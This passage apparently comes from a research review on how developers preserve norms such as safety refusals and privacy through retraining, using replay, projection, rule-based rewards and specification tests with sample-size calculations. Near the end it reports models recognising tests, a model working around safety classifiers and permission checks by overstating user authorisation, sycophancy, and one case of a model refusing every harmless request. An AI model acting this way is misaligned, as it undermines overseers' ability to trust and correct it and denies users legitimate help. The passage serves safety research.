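| Writing refusals in the model's natural style | Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | 74.8% | 58.7% |

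Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments on replay and projection in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first trained Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code. Plain fine-tuning on mathematics did the most damage, while film reviews raised the attack success rate to only 6.2%.

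Their most reliable method was a form of replay called dark experience replay. It stores harmful prompts with the safe model's scores for every possible next token. During later training, an extra term penalises the squared difference between the new model's scores and the stored ones, which pulls the new model towards the safe one on those prompts only. Because the term has its own weight, the protection does not shrink when such prompts are rare in the main data, as it can with an averaged KL penalty.

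Replay needed surprisingly little data, with 250 stored examples for 5,000 mathematics problems. In a harder test, the researchers replaced 10% of the mathematics data with harmful examples. Replaying only 50 stored prompts kept the attack success rate at 3.5%, compared with 76.7% for plain fine-tuning. Replay lowered mathematics accuracy modestly, from 24.8% to 22.0%, when the data contained no harmful examples.

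In the runs with harmful data, replay also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that only look harmful. It refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. The second figure is low because plain fine-tuning had left the model willing to answer almost anything. But a privacy assistant protected by replay might start withholding the office number of Toronto's mayor. Alssum and colleagues stored only harmful prompts with refusals, so storing good answers to borderline requests as well might reduce the problem.

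Projection uses stored examples differently. At each step, the method they tested (A-GEM) computes the gradient *g* of the loss on the new data and the gradient *g*<sub>safe</sub> of the loss on the stored safety examples. If the two point in opposing directions, so that the update would make the model worse on the stored examples, it removes the opposing part:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g \;-\; \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\; g_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{if } g\cdot g_{\text{safe}} < 0$$

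Keeping the new model close to the old one worked almost as well as replay when the training data were harmless. When 10% of the mathematics data were harmful, the attack success rate rose to 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for replay with 250 stored examples. A reward model that favours disclosures would create a similar direct conflict, so replay is probably the better choice for a norm that users sometimes want the model to break.

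It is a little surprising that projection works, because Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning did similar damage whether or not the examples' gradients conflicted with safety. One possible explanation is that conflicts develop during training. A-GEM checks for them at every step, so it could catch conflicts that were not visible at the start.

Projection protects only the directions that developers choose. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to preserve general abilities while training models to be safer. Qwen2.5 7B answered 3.3% of a set of hard factual questions correctly before safety training with DPO and 1.6% afterwards. Protecting a direction computed from helpfulness data raised the score only to 1.9%. Protecting one computed from truthfulness data raised it to 3.2%, and protecting both raised it to 3.4%. The directions also went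 out of date as the model changed. When they were computed only once, at the start, the score was 1.5%, no better than with no protection.

Alssum and colleagues also tested two methods that don't replay old examples during the new training. One penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety, and it left the attack success rate at 44.8% after training on mathematics. The other keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to the old model's. It held the rate to 2.7%, the best result here for a general anchor, and caused fewer needless refusals than replay. But when 20% of the training data were harmful, the rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay. Keeping close to the old model on the new data may therefore be enough when those data are harmless, but fail when a substantial share of them are harmful.

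Selecting examples by gradient doesn't require developers to say what they want to protect. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss. It then measures how strongly each remaining example would change the model, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose effect is closest to the median. Training on a random 20% instead left Qwen2.5's attack success rate at 31.1%, and capping the size of the gradients gave 31.2%, so the benefit did not come simply from using less data or taking smaller steps.

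The examples with the largest gradients were often questions with very short answers, which clashed with the aligned model's wordier style. Ordinary RLHF trains on the model's own answers, which would avoid much of that clash, so the method may add less to RLHF than to supervised fine-tuning. The method also increases computation by about half, and its protection is only partial. In a related test, the aligned Qwen2.5 went along with 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 10.2% after fine-tuning with the method.

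The last approach changes the safety training itself. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, point out that models often refuse with a stock phrase. Half of one Llama model's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a model learns such a phrase quickly, as it would any fixed string, and loses it just as easily. They propose training instead on refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request, in language the model would naturally use.

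Zhang and colleagues trained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. All three models had lower harmful rates at the end with natural refusals than with stock phrases, but much of that advantage was already there before the second round of training. Qwen2.5's harmful rate rose slightly more with natural refusals, from 28.8% to 58.7%, than with stock phrases, from 49.3% to 74.8%. Mistral's rose about 60 points with either. Llama's was the only rise that was clearly smaller with natural refusals, at 26 points compared with 38. The evidence that natural refusals make models safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hold up better under further training.

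In one of their comparisons, a Mistral model gave a harmful answer to 0.06% of the test requests after safety training with DPO, or one answer in 1,560 over three runs. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions then raised the rate to 75.4%, or to 71.3% when the DPO pairs had favoured natural refusals. So a model that violates a norm less than once in 1,000 answers can still begin violating it often after training on data that never mention it. However, this was supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model had not written.

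### Old faults and outdated norms

Keeping a new model close to an old one also preserves the old model's faults. Suppose the reference model flatters users in 10% of relevant answers, and a new reward scores flattery 1 point lower. At β = 1, training reduces flattery only to 3.9%. A β of 0.2 would practically eliminate it, but would also let disclosures rise to 13%. No value of β both keeps disclosures rare and eliminates flattery.

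Norms can also change after developers have built them into a model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a mathematical model of this problem, in which people use personal assistants while the values that suit their society drift. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, and its influence pulls the user back towards that estimate. If the drift is steady, the user's values end up behind society's by:

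$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\ \text{time steps}$$

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from society. With the paper's default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. If the assistant updates five times as fast but pulls just as strongly, the lag falls to 24 steps.

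Tomašev and colleagues assume that people do best by matching society's current values, which is debatable, and they model an assistant's influence on its user, not a KL penalty. But the same reasoning applies to a reference model. If developers never update it, it holds every later version to the norms from when it was trained. Updating it reduces this lag but risks letting violations build up.

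Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by protecting some behaviours and leaving others free to change. They could use a low β in general, so that flattery falls quickly, and add a replay term for prompts that ask for private details. If the privacy norm later changed, they could replace the stored answers. The projection results suggest the same approach, since a model can keep one ability while losing another that nobody protected.

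Selective protection works only for behaviours that developers know they want to keep, which is a reason to list them before retraining. Hou and colleagues, for example, added extra protection for particular tasks only after ChatGLM had stopped giving its own name. Most of the experiments concern refusals of harmful requests, which developers already knew to protect. Only general measures, such as on-policy data and a KL penalty, can protect good habits that nobody has listed.

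## How can a written specification supply and test what the feedback omits?

Replay and projection protect behaviours that developers choose in advance, and a written specification already lists such behaviours. Developers can train on the specification by writing the comparisons that users' feedback lacks or by rewarding answers that follow it. They can also test each new version of the model against it before release. But developers learn less from a test if the model was trained on the same prompts or with the same grader.

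Two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, use written specifications for both training and testing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation, not a claim that its models already behave that way. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and promises to report departures from it in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

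### Writing the missing contrasts

To write a contrast for the privacy norm, a developer starts with a prompt where the norm applies, such as the request for Dan's number. One answer suggests putting a note through Dan's door and gives the city's noise line. The other makes the same suggestions in the same tone and adds an invented mobile number for Dan. The developer marks the first as better because the specification requires it, even if most users would have picked the second.

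The two answers should otherwise match. If every compliant answer were a stiff refusal, the reward model could learn to reward stiffness instead of discretion. The data also need pairs where withholding information is the mistake, such as when someone asks for the office number of Toronto's mayor.

Comparing equally helpful answers shows little about how much weight the norm should get, but developers can set a minimum by making the violating answer more helpful. Suppose disclosing Dan's number makes an answer four points more helpful, and the answer that withholds it is still labelled as better. The reward model then has to give the norm a weight above 4 to rank the pair correctly. Helpful violations are therefore more informative than unhelpful ones, but sampling is unlikely to produce them, even with a prompt for diverse answers.

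In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created training pairs for five common flaws in models' answers: excess length, needless lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each flaw, they searched a preference dataset for pairs in which neither answer had it. When a model satisfies a norm, nearly all pairs are like this. They then had GPT-4o add the flaw to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one.

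Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the reward models on 100 pairs per flaw that differed mainly in that flaw, with three people judging each pair. After the training, the models disagreed with the majority on an average of 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and the people preferred the flawed answer fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Overall scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With 100 pairs per flaw, rises that small could be due to chance. The researchers think the training overcorrected, because the models had already preferred flattery less often than people did.

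Agreement with people is a doubtful standard for judging flattery, though. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while OpenAI's specification discourages sycophancy whether or not users enjoy it. A reward model that rejects flattery more often than users do may match the specification better.

These pairs also fall short of the ideal contrast because they compare a winning answer with a worsened version of one that had already lost, so the flawed answer was usually less helpful too. The researchers did not train a language model against the corrected reward models, so the effect on a model's own answers is unknown.

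Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained language models on data that experts had built from an explicit set of norms. Over about a year, seven scholars turned principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law into roughly 2,800 model answers and 5,400 preference pairs. The researchers added these to the much larger training data of a model with 4 billion parameters. Three of the scholars then compared the resulting models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each one.

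The scholars preferred the model trained on the experts' answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made much less difference. The model trained on both kinds of data won 28.0% of judgements against the model trained on the answers alone and lost 20.9%, a gap that chance could explain (*p* = 0.166). The scholars barely agreed with one another in this comparison (kappa = 0.036), so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

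Other details of the study also count against reading the result as a failure of written contrasts. The new pairs made up under 3% of the preference data, and the model had already trained on most of the preferred answers. In 91% of the pairs, an expert's answer was preferred to a model's, so the two could differ in style as well as in how well they followed the norms. The experts also discarded any question that all the models had answered satisfactorily. This was a sensible use of their time, but it left out norms the models already followed, just as users' feedback does.

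A mistake at OpenAI gives better evidence that missing contrasts can do damage. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared answers to harmful and harmless requests. Only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the trained language model refused every harmless request in the evaluation, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers then included a refusal among the poor answers to every harmless request, and the next model no longer refused everything.

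### Rewarding the rule directly

Mu and colleagues also tried keeping the rules out of the reward model altogether. They split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. During reinforcement learning, a language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. A weighted sum of these estimates, together with a few broader quality grades derived from them, is added to the ordinary reward:

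$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here *R*<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score, each φ is one of the grader's estimates, and each *w* is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content. Whenever answer *a* should rank above answer *b*, the fitting procedure minimises:

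$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

This loss is zero once *a* leads by at least 1 point. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response. The researchers labelled just 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions.

A privacy rule can work without any user complaining about a disclosure. It could use the statement "the answer gives a private person's contact details". Suppose the reward model scores disclosures 1 point higher than otherwise similar compliant answers. The loss reaches zero when the rule subtracts 2 points from a disclosure, leaving it 1 point below the similar answers. At β = 0.2, ideal training then cuts the disclosure rate from 0.1% to about 0.0007%, whereas without the rule it would raise the rate to 13%.

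The penalty works only if the grader detects the disclosure. If a disclosure is worded so that the grader assigns only a 40% probability that it breaks the rule, the penalty is 0.8 points and the disclosure still comes out 0.2 points ahead. Training then makes such disguised disclosures 2.7 times as likely while almost eliminating the obvious ones. The rule also affects only the answers that the model samples in training. Like any automatic checker, it therefore mainly limits violations after they have become more common.

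Mu and colleagues compared three large models, with people who knew the policy well judging the answers:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human comparisons here are the corrected ones. Rule-based rewards had the highest combined score but did not produce the safest model, and their lead over helpfulness data alone is within the margin of error. The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to qualities that are hard to capture in simple rules, such as good essay writing.

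Training on separate rules is an older idea. Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot from 2022, used a reward model trained on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to detect broken rules. Developers have since extended the idea from safety policies to whole specifications. By May 2025, OpenAI listed agreement with its Model Spec among the factors in its rewards. It hasn't published how much this reward affects its models' adherence to norms they already follow.

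### Testing the old and new models

A specification test starts with a list of clauses that an answer can follow or break. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's Constitution and several financial regulations. Three language models then voted on whether an assistant could follow or break each obligation in a single response. The models accepted 68% of the obligations from the developers' specifications but only 25% of those from conduct regulations, which mostly bind companies. An expert checked 56 of the obligations and found 94.6% faithful to the source, although extraction tended to drop qualifiers. Without the word "private", a clause about private contact details could become a ban on giving out any phone number, and an answer that correctly gave the number of the mayor's office would count as a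 violation.

The next step is to write prompts that could lead the model to break each clause. Rhodes and Singer use four per clause: a direct request, a request within a realistic scenario, a borderline case and a prompt that applies adversarial pressure. For the privacy norm, the adversarial prompt might come from a user who claims to be Dan's worried brother. Rhodes and Singer fix the set in advance so that every model answers the same prompts. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues had a language model search for revealing prompts over several rounds, keeping some that drew good answers and some that drew bad ones.

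Developers then give the same prompts to the old and new models and have the same grader score both. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case. The researchers checked these notes by writing answers, having people label them as compliant or not, and seeing whether the grader agreed. Contrasting compliant and non-compliant answers is therefore useful for testing graders as well as for training models.

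The last step is to decide, before seeing the scores, how large a regression will block release. Published reports compare new models with earlier ones but don't always apply such a rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than in Claude Opus 5 but better than in Mythos 5. The new model also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic still released it, which may have been reasonable, and noted that safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of such requests.

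Current models still score well below 100% on following their written specifications. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. With only 596 prompts, the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts, using one of each developer's own models to judge how well its models followed its rules. Anthropic's models scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's, on the rules written for Sparrow, 64%.

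Rhodes and Singer looked at the strictest rules, those phrased with words such as "must". GPT-4o broke OpenAI's strictest rules on 36.2% of prompts. The model's age explains only part of this. On a smaller set of prompts that both models answered, GPT-4o broke the rules 41.5% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which came out after that version of the specification, broke them 31.7% of the time. Two Claude models broke the same OpenAI rules on 22 to 23% of prompts.

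These prompts are meant to be difficult or revealing, so the figures don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The figures also describe a specification as a whole, and many of its clauses are far from satisfied. OpenAI's test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view. If a new model broke a clause half the time, three prompts would reveal at least one violation in 88% of tests. If its violation rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, more than 99% of such tests would reveal no violations.

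### How many answers a test needs

If 3,000 independent answers contain no violations, developers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. At exactly that rate, 3,000 clean answers in a row would be unlikely:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

This sets an upper limit on the new model's violation rate but gives little evidence about whether the rate has changed. In 3,000 answers, a model with a rate of 0.1% would commit three violations on average, and one with a rate of 0.2% would commit six. Comparing two samples of that size would detect the doubling only about 17% of the time.

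For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

By this calculation, detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 answers per clause from each model. Testing all 225 of OpenAI's clauses would take about 5.3 million answers per model. Even if nothing had changed, five or six clauses would appear to have got worse by chance. Guarding against those false alarms would raise the number to about 61,500 answers per clause, so developers would probably reserve tests this large for the clauses where a violation does most harm.

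The answers also need to come from many different prompts. If the model broke the norm on only 1% of prompts, a set of 235 would contain about two of them and have a 9% chance of containing none, even if developers reached 23,500 answers by sampling 100 for each prompt. Giving both models the same prompts removes some of the noise, but doesn't help if the set is missing the prompts on which the model breaks the norm.

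Harder prompts reduce the number of answers by making violations more common:

| Old model's violation rate | New model's violation rate | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

The saving holds only if retraining affects hard and ordinary prompts alike. Rhodes and Singer's results suggest that it may not, since pressure affects models very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's compliance score fell by 0.213 between direct and adversarial prompts, while the scores of the two Claude models rose slightly. So we can't multiply a violation rate under pressure by a fixed factor to get the everyday rate. A new model might resist manipulation better than the old one and still disclose more to people who ask directly.

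Developers can make the test somewhat more realistic by finding out where violations occur and how common those situations are. Suppose the assistant discloses private details only when a user argues with its first refusal. If users argue in 1% of relevant conversations and the assistant gives in during 10% of those, its overall disclosure rate is 0.1%. About 200 answers per model in this situation would be enough to detect a doubling of the 10% rate. But they would miss any new disclosures in the other 99% of conversations, so the test would still need a large sample of ordinary prompts.

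The rule for blocking release matters as much as the number of answers. If developers block a release only when they find a statistically significant rise, the model will nearly always pass a small test. It would be safer to require evidence that any rise is below a stated limit. If the true rate remains at 0.1%, showing that it hasn't doubled takes about 15,700 answers from each model, again with 80% power.

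### Norms that the test leaves out

A specification can't help with a good habit that nobody wrote down. Norms also get lost while developers are building the test. Rhodes and Singer's models rejected some items, and an expert reviewed a small sample of them. The expert would have kept over half of the sampled items that came from developers' specifications, because such documents often describe good behaviour without phrasing it as a rule. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking models for prohibited content.

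Expert review can catch some of what is missing. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Afterwards, it said it would give more weight to hands-on checks by its staff and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Experts can notice a change that no clause in the specification mentions, but they can't read enough answers to reliably notice a rare one. Someone who reads 300 relevant answers has a 26% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in 1,000.

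Experts are also needed when a clause is badly worded. Under OpenAI's clause on imminent harm, models should give a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that their graders applied this literally and marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A rule-based reward built on that clause could have trained a model to withhold life-saving instructions. Reading a sample of the failed answers is a quick way to find such mistakes before training on them.

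### Graders with blind spots

Automated graders differ in strictness. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies rescore the same answers, one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 between graders, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. This supports comparing old and new models under one grader and distrusting the absolute scores. Rhodes and Singer also found little sign that their main grader, a Claude model, favoured other Claude models. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest-scoring model, so a second grader would be a useful check.

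Using several graders doesn't correct a bias they all share. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were asked to choose the better answer, they picked the flattering one about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These models were judging general quality, and might have chosen flattering answers less often if given a written rule against flattery. But if graders miss one kind of violation and retraining makes it more common, the model's score can improve while its behaviour gets worse. The risk is greatest when the same grader also supplied the training reward, because training then favours the violations that grader misses. Mu and colleagues acknowledged this overlap in their automated tests and added human evaluations.

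False alarms are a more ordinary problem when violations are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of compliant answers. If 0.1% of answers are violations, more than 90% of its flags are wrong, and detecting a doubling of the violation rate from the flags alone would take about 220,000 answers per model. If people checked every flagged answer, about 26,000 answers per model would be enough, and they would read fewer than 300 flagged answers for the old model and slightly more for the new one. This seems a much better use of expert time than reading answers at random, although it can't recover violations the grader missed.

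### Tests that models recognise

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. Judging by its internal activity, it also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour. That is fairly reassuring about broad measures of conduct, but a modest effect could matter for a rare violation. If a model disclosed private details in 0.1% of test answers and 0.2% of real ones, the rate would double in real use, but any general score would hardly change.

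The best reply is to compare the old and new models on real prompts. Developers can take a sample of past conversations in which the norm applied, have both models write the next answer, and grade the results without sending them to anyone. Anthropic's April 2026 system card includes a similar test, which resamples transcripts from its coding tool to look for destructive actions. If the privacy norm applies to 1% of prompts, developers would have to search 2.35 million conversations to find 23,500 relevant prompts. The largest companies have that many conversations, but the search has to respect users' privacy.

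Monitoring a model in use can reveal even rarer behaviour. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The violation rate as defined for the privacy norm would be higher, because it would count only outputs where the model had an opportunity to get around a check. Monitoring finds violations only after the model is in use, though here the use was internal.

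### Tests that developers select by

A test loses value when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions, all with a true violation rate of 0.1%, and test each on 3,000 answers. Each version has only a 5% chance of showing no violations, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. If the developers release that version, its result supports an upper limit of about 0.2% on its violation rate, twice the limit for a version chosen in advance. They can avoid this problem by reserving a separate set of prompts to test the version they choose.

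Over time, developers learn which test prompts their models fail and adjust the training to fix those failures, so scores rise faster than overall behaviour improves. Changing the test prompts regularly limits this. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it planned to keep adding test cases, especially ones discovered through real use. Scores on different sets of prompts aren't comparable, so developers have to run each new set on the old model as well as the new one, which means keeping old versions in working order.

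New prompts still test clauses that the model has trained on. A stricter check is to keep a few clauses out of training and see whether the model still follows them. If compliance with those clauses falls after retraining, other good habits that training doesn't cover may be eroding too. Because training doesn't reinforce the held-out clauses, they should be ones where a violation does little harm. But a result for a harmless formatting rule might then be weak evidence about privacy clauses. Published specifications are also hard to hold out completely, since a later model's pretraining data may include them.

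Tests can at least distinguish following a specification from being generally well behaved. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's evaluations, describes scenarios built around 40 areas where the behaviour set out in Claude's Constitution differs from that of a generic well-behaved model. An investigator model creates the scenarios, and each conversation is scored from −3 to +3. The evaluation uses infrastructure from a broader audit, which runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary on the same site. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. Since Anthropic also trains on that document, the score is better evidence that the training worked than that habits outside the document survived.
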